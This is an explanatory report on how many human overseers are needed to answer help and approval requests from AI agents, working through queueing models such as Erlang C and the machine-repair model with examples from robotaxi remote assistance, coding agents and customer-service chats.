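# Staffing shared pools of human overseers for AI agents: Erlang models, pooling and surges

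## How AI agents come to share a pool of human overseers

An AI agent is software that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages, placing orders or driving a car. Organisations that run agents usually want a person to settle certain matters, so the agent sends that person a question and waits for the answer. When hundreds of agents send questions to the same few people, a queue forms, and someone has to decide how many people should be on duty. Agents stand idle or go ahead without an answer if there are too few people, while having too many means that people spend most of a shift waiting for work. Telephone companies faced the same choice more than a century ago, and call centre managers still use the resulting mathematics.

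In this report, "agent" means the AI system that asks for help, although call-centre research and robotaxi companies use the word for their human staff. An overseer is the person who answers. A help request is a single question, request for approval or escalation that an agent sends to an overseer.

### Why an agent stops to ask

Developers build in some of the stops. An approval gate blocks an action, such as a payment or the deletion of a database, until a person approves it. By default, users of Claude Code, a programming agent, must approve each action manually, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Other stops occur because the agent is uncertain or lacks something it needs.

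For the same study, Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next halt). In 35% of cases, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches. It asked for diagnostic information or test results in 21%, clarification of a vague request in 13%, and a missing password or access right in 12%. Only 11% were requests for approval, though this count may miss permission prompts in the middle of a turn. The mix of requests affects staffing because choosing between two designs probably takes a person much longer than supplying a password. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

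Driverless cars stop for similar reasons. In February 2026 US senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and his office published the replies as *company responses to rao letter* (2026). At May Mobility, overseers suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, which is in effect an approval gate. When a Motional vehicle meets unusual traffic controls, it stops safely and sends a description of the scene with a proposed plan, and the overseer approves the plan or suggests another. Waymo's cars request help from remote staff when a situation is ambiguous, even if the software could confidently proceed.

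The number of requests depends partly on where a developer sets the threshold for asking, and changes as the software improves. Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles. After the company improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, that share fell to about 6%.

### Why one person per agent costs too much

The simplest arrangement gives each agent its own overseer, as when a programmer sits with one coding agent. This is tolerable while the agent stops often, and Anthropic put the median turn in Claude Code at about 45 seconds. But between autumn 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is too long to pay someone to watch just to answer one question. Approving every step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic found some form of human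 involvement in 87% of agents' actions on minimal-complexity tasks, against 67% on high-complexity ones.

The example company used here and in later calculations has four departments. Each department runs 120 agents, which together send 120 help requests an hour. An overseer takes five minutes on average to handle a request. If every agent had its own overseer, the company would need 480 people on duty at once, and each would work for five minutes an hour and wait for the other 55. Each department has only enough work to occupy ten people full time.

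The obvious remedy is to send all of a department's requests to one team, where any free overseer takes the next request. This saves most of the wages. But when an agent needs an overseer, all of them may now be busy with other agents' requests, which could never happen when each agent had its own overseer.

### A working example: Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, described its shared team of overseers in a reply to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The car starts each exchange, and nobody watches a vehicle or group of vehicles in case it needs help. Software matches the request with a free overseer certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean. Others call for a suggested path around an obstacle. The overseer sends an answer, which the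 car can use or reject, and then returns to what Waymo calls the "work assignment pool" to wait for a request from another vehicle.

Waymo says overseers answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car keeps driving and making its own decisions in the meantime. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the problem itself before the overseer answers. A software agent that halts at an approval gate can't proceed until an overseer answers, so a slow answer delays it more.

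Waymo divides its pool of overseers by certifying them for specific tasks, and only a senior group in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. The rest work staggered shifts at sites in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. When one site fails, the software passes its work to another. Waymo measures each overseer on correctness and handling time.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 overseers are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per overseer. The fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, so the number of cars on the road per overseer must be lower. Assigning one overseer to each vehicle would have meant filling 3,000 posts around the clock, each of which takes more than four full-time employees.

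Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated the figure of 70 on 31 March, and no later count of staff appears to be public. The fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by October 2026, and Waymo planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). At 43 vehicles per overseer, those fleets would need about 93 and 467 overseers on duty. The real numbers will probably be lower, because Waymo says that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves and that it will adjust staffing to match. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) said that the expansion will require teleoperators who steer the cars remotely, but Waymo says that its overseers only advise. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an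 hour, but by February it had never used the tool outside training.

Outsiders cannot check whether 70 overseers are more than Waymo needs or barely enough, because Waymo does not disclose its request rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) criticizes all seven companies for withholding this rate. However, Waymo's public figures can be used to estimate the most time overseers could spend on each ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars give over 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles. Overseers therefore average at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, or 11 seconds per mile, and less in practice because they are not always busy.

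Overseers need to be accurate as well as fast. The senator's report also cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an overseer and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A team that answers within seconds can still give wrong answers, which queueing calculations don't detect.

### The basic quantities

Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, published his first paper on telephone traffic in 1909. He wanted to know how many lines and operators an exchange needed to keep callers from waiting too long. Call centres still use the formulas he published in 1917 for exchanges with many lines, and telephone engineers later named their unit of load after him. In a shared pool of overseers for AI agents, the overseers correspond to Erlang's operators and the agents' help requests to the calls.

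His starting point was the pattern of arrivals. Calls form a Poisson process when they come at a steady average rate and independently of one another, so that a call in this minute does not change the odds of a call in the next. If λ is the average number of arrivals per minute, the probability of exactly k arrivals in t minutes is

P(k) = e^(−λt) (λt)^k / k!

A department in the example receives two requests a minute on average. By this formula, 13.5% of minutes bring no requests and about 5%, or roughly three minutes an hour, bring five or more. Chance alone produces this variation, even when nothing has gone wrong.

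The Poisson process describes requests for help well when many agents each ask rarely and for unrelated reasons. It fails when one event makes many agents ask at once, as a San Francisco blackout did with Waymo's cars in December 2025.

Review time is the time an overseer spends on one request, and S is its mean. The offered load, R, is the arrival rate multiplied by S, and is measured in erlangs. For one department, 120 requests an hour times one twelfth of an hour gives 10 erlangs, which means that ten overseers would be busy on average if no request ever had to wait. Offered load does not depend on how many overseers are on duty.

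If there are N overseers, their utilisation, the share of their time they spend on requests, is R/N. In a department where R is 10, twelve overseers would be busy 10/12 of the time, or 83%. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that it monitors utilisation across its centres in real time. If necessary it brings in more overseers, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the load by making fewer robotaxis available.

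| | One department | All four |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 120 | 480 |
| Help requests per hour | 120 | 480 |
| Mean review time (S) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Offered load (R) | 10 erlangs | 40 erlangs |
| Fewest overseers who can keep up | 11 | 41 |

The last row requires eleven overseers because ten can handle 120 requests an hour only if they are never idle. When requests arrive at random, overseers sometimes have nothing to review. They can't make up that lost time later, so the queue grows without limit over time.

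Under Little's law, L = λW, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, the average number of requests in a system (L) equals the arrival rate (λ) times the average time each request spends there (W). If a department receives two requests a minute, and each waits one minute on average before a five-minute review, then an average of 2 × 6 = 12 agents are stopped at any moment, ten under review and two in the queue. The law requires only that the system is stable over the long run, so arrivals need not be Poisson and requests can be served in any order. A manager can also use it to estimate waiting times from the number of stopped agents. If spot checks find 24 agents stopped on average, each request is taking an average of 12 minutes, seven of them spent waiting.

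### Why a queue forms when there are enough people

In a small example, Ana and Ben share a queue of requests, and each review takes one of them exactly five minutes. Together they can complete eight reviews between 9:00 and 9:20, but only six requests arrive in that time.

- **9:00** The first request arrives. Ana takes it and will be busy until 9:05.
- **9:01** The second arrives, and Ben takes it. He will be busy until 9:06.
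- **9:02** The third arrives and has to wait.
- **9:03** The fourth arrives and waits behind it.
- **9:05** Ana finishes and takes the third request, three minutes after it arrived.
- **9:06** Ben finishes and takes the fourth, which has also waited three minutes.
- **9:10** Ana finishes and finds the queue empty. A minute later Ben does too.
- **9:14** The fifth request arrives, and Ana starts on it at once.
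- **9:15** The sixth arrives. Ben starts at once and finishes at 9:20.

Ana and Ben worked for 30 of their 40 minutes, a utilisation of 75%, but a third of the requests had to wait. If the six requests had arrived evenly, one every three minutes and twenty seconds, none would have waited. The pair had spare time after 9:10, but that was too late to help the agents that had asked at 9:02 and 9:03.

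Uneven review times lengthen the waits. Suppose the first request takes Ana nine minutes and the fifth takes one, which keeps the total work at 30 minutes. The third request now waits four minutes and the fourth waits six, so the total waiting time rises from six minutes to ten.

The same thing happens in a department with twelve overseers, two more than the average load requires. In about one of every five five-minute periods, 13 or more requests arrive, and if each takes five minutes to review, at least one must wait. Erlang's waiting formula, now known as Erlang C, gives the probability of a wait for any R and N.

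## Estimating how much human work the agents will create

A manager chooses the number of overseers, but has to estimate the offered load R first. R is the product of three quantities that an organisation can log:

R = agents running × requests per agent-hour × mean review time in hours

Counting requests per agent-hour lets the manager recalculate R when the number of agents changes. If one department of the example company adds 30 agents to its 120 and they do the same kind of work, R rises from 10 erlangs to 12.5.

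### Counting requests and timing reviews

For each request, the software should record its type, which agent sent it, when it arrived, when an overseer opened it and when the answer went out. Review time starts when the overseer opens the request and includes reading the context, deciding, writing the answer and any follow-up that keeps the overseer from taking the next request. Breaks and absences are added separately.

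Reading can take up much of a review. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed 960 approval decisions by 80 volunteers. The median decision took 16 seconds when the prompt gave only a short description of the action, and 23 seconds when it added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. It took 39 seconds with the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. Rearranging the same information to show how the earlier steps led to the action cut this to 33 seconds. A redesigned screen can therefore double the load even if the agents' behavior doesn't change. These figures are medians, but R requires the mean, which is usually higher because a few reviews take very long.

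When overseers handle several requests at once, it is harder to measure how much time each one takes. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 customer service chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Workers typically had about three chats open at once, and the average chat lasted 462 seconds, but the worker was active in it for only 248. A manager who used the longer figure would overestimate the load by 86%.

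The log should also show how much review times vary, because a long review holds up the requests behind it, as Ana's nine-minute review did. A common measure is the squared coefficient of variation, c², which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is zero when every review takes the same time. On Taobao the standard deviation of active time was 240 seconds, almost as large as the mean, which gives a c² of 0.94.

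With review times that uneven, a short log can give a poor estimate of R. If requests arrive independently, a log of 400, which one department generates in a little over three hours, gives R to within about 14% at 95% confidence. A true load of 10 could be estimated as 8.6, which twelve overseers would handle comfortably, or as 11.4, which would nearly overload them. Logging a 40-hour week, or 4,800 requests, reduces the margin to about 4%.

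Some requests come back because the first answer didn't resolve them. On Taobao, 43% of chats led the customer to get in touch again about the same issue within seven days. A forecast based on the number of new tasks has to add these repeats, while one based on a log of all incoming requests already includes them. If every request, including a repeat, comes back with probability p, each new request generates an average of 1/(1 − p) requests, counting itself, or 1.75 when p is 43%. Labelling each repeat with the original request's ID makes p easy to calculate.

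### Published figures are scarce

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both how many requests deployed software agents send per hour and how long people take to answer them. The available studies each provide part of this information.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, far below the share in Anthropic's February study. The users are early adopters and may not be typical, but the gap is large enough that neither figure is safe to use elsewhere. Users also interrupted 4.5% of turns and responded to 46% with a correction, a rejection or a failure report. A log of help requests would therefore miss most of the human work in these sessions, because the agent had not asked for it.

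Request rates also change quickly, so an estimate of R may be badly out of date after a few months. Anthropic found that human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The Taobao experiment comes closest to a shared team. An AI agent handled 11,069 chats under the supervision of human workers, who took over 65% of them. Monitoring software flagged the problem as beyond the agent's abilities in 44% of the chats and detected a frustrated customer in 9%. Workers stepped in on their own initiative in another 12%. Chats that people took over lasted roughly 10% to 41% longer than similar chats that people handled from the start, although these durations include the agent's part. The agent dates from 2024, and a current one would probably need less help.

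An organisation therefore has to measure its own agents, preferably in a pilot before it hires a team.

### The asking threshold sets the load

An agent's asking threshold is the level of uncertainty or risk at which it stops to ask a person. Suppose each agent in the department makes 50 decisions an hour and asks about the riskiest 2% of them, which is one request an hour. If the developers lower the threshold slightly, so that the agents ask about 2.4%, requests rise by 20%, from 120 to 144 an hour, and R rises from 10 to 12. Twelve overseers could handle the original work with two people to spare, but the department now needs at least 13 to keep up.

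This calculation assumes that the additional requests take five minutes each, like the others. They may be quicker to settle, because they are the cases the agent rated less worrying. If they took two minutes each, R would rise only to 10.8. Trying the new threshold on a few agents would show which figure is closer.

Developers also choose what each approval covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask about each action, about a whole plan, or once for an entire session. Others let the agent work inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when an action would reach outside it. If the department's agents asked about all 50 decisions an hour, and each approval took 16 seconds, R would be about 27 erlangs. At 39 seconds each, it would be 65. Review time also depends on how the overseer can respond, since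 some products let them edit the action or attach comments as well as approve or reject it.

Under Claude Code's old default, programmers had to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have instead sent each action to a classifier, a program that blocks risky actions and lets the rest proceed. After a block, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. Manual approvals return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block.

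Users sometimes change the rule themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some switch off approval prompts altogether because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. The log may therefore show a low request rate only because users had turned the prompts off.

### Why the remaining requests take longer

As agents improve, they ask humans for help less often, but the human workload usually falls more slowly than the number of requests. In *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) model a chatbot or a junior worker as a gatekeeper that tries to solve each problem and passes the ones it can't solve to an expert. They interviewed staff at BlackBeltHelp, which answers questions for universities and trains its chatbots on the most common questions first, then on rarer and more complex ones. Most of the easy requests therefore never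 reach the experts.

Suppose that 80 of a department's 120 hourly requests are simple and take three minutes to review, while 40 are hard and take nine. The mean is five minutes and R is 10. Better software then lets the agents settle 60 of the simple requests without a human. The number of requests halves, but the mean review time rises to seven minutes, so R falls only to 7. A manager who kept using the old mean would calculate R as 5 and might put six people on duty, too few to keep up with the requests.

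The handover from the gatekeeper to a person can also add work. In the model, a chatbot can make only a "cold transfer", which passes on none of the context, so the person has to start again. If this added a minute to each of the 60 remaining requests, R would be 8. In their numerical examples, Dada and colleagues found that after adding a chatbot, it is sometimes more profitable to keep all the human staff and let them spend longer on each request.

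### When faster tasks lengthen the queue

An agent can reduce the average time people spend on a task and still make everyone wait longer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows how this happens in a model of a team that can either do tasks itself or check AI drafts.

Tasks arrive as a Poisson process at rate λ. Doing one by hand takes an average of τ_H hours. With AI, the draft costs no human time, but a person spends r hours checking it. The probability that an error gets past the check is

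p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the error rate without any checking, p∞ is the rate of errors that no amount of checking finds, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the one before. A missed error returns to the same team and takes an average of m hours to repair, so the mean human time per task is

τ_A = r + p(r) m

In the main example, doing a task by hand takes an hour. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses, and each repair takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes. With AI, a task therefore takes an average of 51 minutes of human work, 15% less than by hand. But most tasks now take 30 minutes and a few take nearly three hours, so c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

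The model treats the whole team as a single server. For that case the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result from the 1930s, gives

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × τ

where τ is the mean time per task and ρ = λτ is utilisation. The wait therefore depends on the spread of task times as well as on their mean. AI lengthens the average wait when

(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) > (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − λτ_A)/(1 − λτ_H)

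The left side measures how much less predictable the work has become. The right side combines the time saved per task with the extra spare capacity that results. When the team is lightly loaded, spare capacity is worth little and the spread dominates. Near saturation, a small saving in average time shortens the queue a great deal. In the example, the two effects balance at 0.76 tasks an hour:

| Tasks per hour | Average wait, all by hand | Average wait, AI drafts |
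|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.90 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

The size of the penalty depends partly on the model's treatment of rework, which adds the repair to the original task as if the reviewer did both in one sitting. In practice, a missed error often comes back days later as a separate request. If such returns arrived independently, the average wait at 0.5 tasks an hour would be about 33 minutes, almost the same as by hand, though 15% of tasks would have to wait twice. Assuming a single server also exaggerates the delay. In a team of twelve, a three-hour case occupies one overseer while the other eleven keep working. Uneven review times still lengthen waits in a larger team, but by fewer minutes.

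The model can also be used to test whether AI would help a team that already has too much to do. AI can help only if τ_A, including both checking and repairs, is less than τ_H and AI handles enough of the tasks. If 1.1 one-hour tasks arrive per hour at a team that can complete one per hour, at least 61% must go through AI before the queue stops growing. The test is unreliable if the log omits repairs because another department or the customer deals with the missed errors, which makes τ_A look smaller than it is.

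Review times should be measured when the queue is short, because times logged during a backlog may be shorter than a proper review requires. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute of checking delays every task behind it, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm from errors checks fewer drafts when the team is busy. In one of their calculations, as risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, the reviewer's cut-off for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%.

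### Learning the rates while the system runs

A new system has no log from which to calculate R. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates the rates while the system runs. The system has a chatbot, one human worker and several types of task, with one task arriving in each time slot. For each type k, the algorithm must learn the probability p_k that the chatbot succeeds when fully used, and the probability μ_k that the worker finishes a task in one slot. It learns p_k only by trying the chatbot on type-k tasks, and μ_k only when the worker attempts them.

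If λ_k is the share of tasks that are of type k, the worker can keep up only if

Σ λ_k (1 − p_k)/μ_k ≤ 1

The left side is the offered load, in erlangs, that remains after the chatbot has tried everything. With the values in the paper's simulation, the load would be 2.52 without the chatbot and 0.68 with it. The proofs require some slack, so the remaining load must be below 1.

Using the chatbot costs money, so the algorithm sends a task to it only when enough tasks of that type are waiting for the worker. Its estimates of both rates are optimistic, so it tries options it knows little about. Montanari and colleagues prove that over T tasks of K types, the total cost exceeds that of the best policy with full knowledge by an amount that grows no faster than K√(T log T). The extra cost per task therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and so does the backlog as a fraction of all tasks received.

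Neither guarantee limits how long a request waits. In a run of 30,000 tasks, with the simulation's values and the setting used in the proof, about 92 tasks of the most common type would have to be in the queue before the algorithm used the chatbot on another. That may be acceptable for emails, but not for agents that sit idle until someone answers. The authors tested the algorithm only on simulated tasks. They assume that a worker can drop one task for another at any moment and that the system detects immediately whether the chatbot has succeeded, so they leave out the missed errors that cause the rework in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

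## Computing waiting times with the Erlang C formula

Once a manager has estimated the offered load R, they can use the Erlang C formula to calculate what share of requests will wait, and for how long, with any number of overseers N. Call centres commonly use the formula to plan staffing for each half-hour or hour of the day, according to the research review *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003).

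### What the model assumes

Queueing theorists call the underlying model M/M/N. The first M means that requests arrive as a Poisson process, the second means that review times follow an exponential distribution, and N is the number of overseers. If the mean review time is five minutes, 63% of reviews take less than five minutes and 5% take more than 15.

The exponential distribution also has no memory. A review that has already lasted ten minutes will take another five minutes on average, the same as one that has just begun. Herzog, in *Proof of the Erlang C formula*, shows that no other continuous distribution has this property. The property simplifies the mathematics because the number of requests in the system is enough to predict what happens next.

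The model also assumes that average rates stay constant, that any overseer can take any request, that the oldest request goes first, and that every request stays in the queue until an overseer takes it. Choosing requests in a different order changes how many wait very long, but it doesn't change the mean wait as long as the choice ignores how long the reviews will take. Later sections cover timeouts and arrivals that are not Poisson.

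Recent papers on AI oversight make the same assumptions. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a pool of human experts, with exponential review times, who take the tasks that an AI system doesn't handle itself. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, uses Erlang C for the questions that agents escalate to people. But it defines the arrival rate per agent, and the formula needs the total from all agents. In the example department, a manager who entered one request an hour instead of 120 would get a load of a twelfth of an erlang and a predicted wait of almost zero.

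### Deriving the delay probability

The delay probability, C, is the chance that a new request finds every overseer busy. To calculate it, let p(n) be the share of time when n requests are in the system, either waiting or under review.

The number of requests rises by one when an agent submits one and falls by one when an overseer finishes one. After it rises from n to n + 1, it has to fall back to n before it can do so again. Over a long period, rises from n to n + 1 must therefore be as frequent as falls from n + 1 to n.

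Rises from n to n + 1 happen at a rate of λp(n). When n + 1 requests are in the system and each has an overseer, reviews finish at a rate of (n + 1)/S. If there are more requests than overseers, only N reviews are under way, and they finish at a rate of N/S. Setting rises equal to falls, with R = λS, gives

p(n + 1) = p(n) × R/(n + 1), when n is less than N

p(n + 1) = p(n) × R/N, when n is N or more

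Suppose Ana and Ben now receive one five-minute request every five minutes on average, so that R is 1 and N is 2. Then p(1) equals p(0), p(2) is half of p(0), p(3) is a quarter, and so on. The terms from p(2) onwards add up to p(0), so Ana and Ben are both free a third of the time, only one of them is busy another third, and both are busy the remaining third. Because Poisson requests are equally likely to arrive at any moment, a third of them have to wait, even though utilisation is only 50%.

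The same steps for any R and N give the Erlang C formula:

C = A / (1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(N−1)/(N−1)! + A), where A = (R^N/N!) × N/(N − R)

The terms before A cover the states in which at least one overseer is free. A is the sum of the terms for all the other states, which form a geometric series because each term is R/N times the one before.

### A recursion for spreadsheets

The factorials become too large for an ordinary spreadsheet above 170 overseers. A recursion avoids them by first calculating B(n), the share of requests that n overseers would turn away if there were no queue at all. This is Erlang's other well-known formula, Erlang B. The calculation starts with no overseers, when every request is lost, and adds one at a time:

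B(0) = 1

B(n) = R × B(n−1) / (n + R × B(n−1))

Sztrik (2016), in *Basic Queueing Theory*, shows how to convert the result into the delay probability:

C = B(N) / (1 − (R/N)(1 − B(N)))

For a department with R = 10, B(1) is 10/11, or 0.909, and B(2) is 9.09/11.09, or 0.820. Continuing down the column gives B(11) = 0.163 and B(12) = 0.120. With twelve overseers, C is therefore 0.120/(1 − 0.833 × 0.880), or about 0.45.

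### From delay probability to waiting time

When every overseer is busy, the number of requests in the queue averages R/(N − R). Multiplying by C gives the average over all times, and Little's law converts this queue length into a wait:

mean wait = C × S/(N − R)

The chance that a request waits longer than t is

P(W > t) = C × e^(−(N − R)t/S)

These formulas give the following results for one department, with R = 10 and S = 5 minutes:

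| Overseers | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Wait over 1 minute | Wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 3.4 minutes | 56% | 25% |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 67 seconds | 30% | 6% |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 29 seconds | 16% | 1.4% |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 13 seconds | 8% | 0.3% |

The twelfth overseer cuts the mean wait by more than two minutes, the thirteenth by 39 seconds and the fourteenth by 15.

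The mean wait includes requests that don't wait at all. With twelve overseers, 55% of requests go straight to a person, and the others wait 2.5 minutes on average. Anyone staffing a pool to meet a deadline should therefore use the tail formula. In a worked example in *SARC*, a manager has ten minutes to approve a purchase order of €50,000 or more before the software denies it. *SARC* tests whether there are enough staff by checking that the mean wait is shorter than the deadline. Eleven overseers would pass with a mean wait of 3.4 minutes, yet 9% of requests would still be in the queue after ten minutes. With twelve overseers, the figure is 0.8%.

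### What happens near full utilisation

When all overseers are busy, they finish N/S requests a minute while R/S new ones arrive, so the queue shrinks by (N − R)/S a minute on average. Twelve overseers complete 2.4 requests a minute and receive two, so the queue shrinks by 0.4 a minute, compared with 0.2 for eleven overseers. Halving the spare capacity doubles the time needed to clear any queue, so waits grow roughly in proportion to 1/(N − R).

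Recovery from a backlog slows in the same way. If an outage leaves 20 requests waiting, fourteen overseers need an average of 25 minutes to clear them, twelve need 50, and eleven need 100. Ordinary backlogs are also larger when there is less spare capacity. When everyone is busy, the queue averages five requests with twelve overseers and ten with eleven. Clearing that average queue takes twelve overseers 12.5 minutes and eleven overseers 50 minutes, four times as long.

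Slow recovery also makes the formula less reliable for short periods. The formula describes a steady state, in which the effects of the starting conditions have worn off. A queue with eleven overseers may take several hours to reach that state, so the average wait in any one hour could be far from 3.4 minutes.

Small errors in R matter much more when spare capacity is low. If requests rise by 5%, R rises from 10 to 10.5. The mean wait then rises from 13 to 20 seconds with fourteen overseers, but from 3.4 to 8.3 minutes with eleven. A log of 400 requests is therefore too short to choose between eleven overseers and twelve.

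When N equals R, the ratio R/N is 1, so every state from N upwards is equally likely. Infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1, so no steady state exists and the queue tends to grow. Ten overseers starting with an empty queue would have about 30 requests waiting after eight hours on average, and a new request would then wait about 15 minutes. Working four times as long would double the average queue. If R were 11, ten overseers would fall behind by a further 12 requests every hour.

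Call-centre data show the same steep rise. Gans and colleagues plot the average wait against utilisation for each of 3,867 hours at a fairly small call centre in 1999. The points scatter widely, but averaging neighbouring points gives a curve with the shape the formula predicts.

### When review times vary more or less

Real review times are not exactly exponential. In the early 1960s, the British mathematician John Kingman worked out how variability affects waiting in a busy queue with one server. *C.3 Non-Markovian Queues and Approximations*, an appendix to an online textbook, gives the version for several servers, which Ward Whitt used in 1983:

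mean wait ≈ (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × the Erlang C mean wait

Here c_s² is the squared coefficient of variation of review times, and c_a² is the same measure for the times between arrivals. Both equal 1 in the M/M/N model, so the multiplier is 1. Bursts of requests raise c_a², but with Poisson arrivals c_a² is 1, so only variation in review times changes the multiplier.

With twelve overseers, the Erlang C formula gives a wait of 67 seconds. If every review took exactly five minutes, c_s² would be zero and the wait would fall to about 34 seconds. The human workers in the Taobao experiment had a c_s² of 0.94, which gives 65 seconds, so the exponential assumption would have worked well there. The AI drafts in the example by Bartolucci and Vivo had a c_s² of 1.25, which would give 76 seconds.

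Mixing kinds of request makes review times more variable. In the earlier mix of 80 simple requests and 40 hard ones an hour, c_s² for the whole stream is 1.64 if review times are exponential within each group. The mean wait is then 89 seconds, a third longer than the Erlang C formula gives for the same load.

Kingman's formula is less dependable for teams than for a single server. In *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1-ρ) scaling*, Li and Goldberg (2017) proved that the average queue grows no faster than in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation, however many servers there are. This confirms how queues behave near full utilisation, but not the multiplier on 1/(1 − ρ). They cite earlier work showing that two queues with the same means and variances can have very different average waits.

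This is because the same c_s² can describe quite different work. It may be high because many reviews run to 20 minutes, which regularly ties up several overseers at once, or because one review in ten thousand takes all day, which occasionally leaves an otherwise normal team one person short. Gans and colleagues recommend the approximation for teams of up to a few dozen busy people and warn that it can be inaccurate for larger ones. A manager with a log of review times can check the estimate by simulating the queue with those times.

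### When a stopped agent can't ask again

Erlang C assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue is. That is reasonable for a call centre with a million customers, but less so for a department with only 120 agents. An agent that stops to wait for an answer can't send another request, so when 20 agents are waiting, only 100 can send one.

Engineers met this problem in factories, where a few mechanics looked after a fixed number of machines. A machine that is waiting for repair can't break down again, so new repair requests slow down when a large share of the machines are already waiting (*Machine Repairman Model*, a page from the software company LINDO). The standard solution is the machine-repair model, which also goes by several other names (Sztrik, 2001, *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*).

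The derivation needs only one change. If there are m agents and each running agent asks at a rate of ν, then requests arrive at a rate of (m − n)ν when n agents are stopped. Balancing rises and falls as before gives

p(n + 1) = p(n) × (m − n)νS / (n + 1), when n is less than N

p(n + 1) = p(n) × (m − n)νS / N, when n is N or more

The model has only m + 1 states, so a spreadsheet can calculate their relative probabilities and divide each by the total. The mean wait is the average queue length divided by the average arrival rate.

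The table compares the two models for a department of 120 agents. Each row uses the value of ν at which the department sends 120 requests an hour in total, the rate recorded in its log.

| Overseers | Mean wait, Erlang C | Mean wait, machine-repair model |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.4 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 12 | 67 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 13 | 29 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 14 | 13 seconds | 9 seconds |

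Erlang C overstates the wait by about 40% to 80% here, and the error is largest when the team is busiest. The delay probability changes less, falling from 45% to 41% with twelve overseers. If the same number of requests came from thousands of agents that each asked rarely, the two models would give almost the same results.

The machine-repair model has a steady state even when N equals R. If two of the department's twelve overseers go home, Erlang C can't be used to calculate a mean wait for the remaining ten, but in the machine-repair model the mean wait settles at 3.7 minutes. The queue stays limited because the agents get less done. About 17 of the 120 agents are stopped at any moment, and the whole group sends 114 requests an hour instead of 120. A manager who looked only at waiting times would miss this lost work.

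The request rate also has to match the model. For Erlang C, the rate per agent is the number of requests divided by all the hours agents were switched on, including the time they spent stopped. Dividing by running time alone gives ν. If each agent asks once per hour of running time, the 120 agents send only about 110 requests an hour, because some are always stopped. The mean wait with twelve overseers is then 23 seconds. Multiplying 120 agents by one request an hour and using Erlang C would predict 67 seconds, almost three times as long.

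### When agents keep asking

Some agents divide their work into sub-tasks that run in parallel. A question then stops only one sub-task, while the others continue and may raise more questions. If every agent in the department ran four independent sub-tasks, there would be 480 possible sources of requests instead of 120. With the same 120 requests an hour and twelve overseers, the mean wait would be 60 seconds. This is closer to the Erlang C figure of 67 seconds than to the 45 seconds for agents that stop completely.

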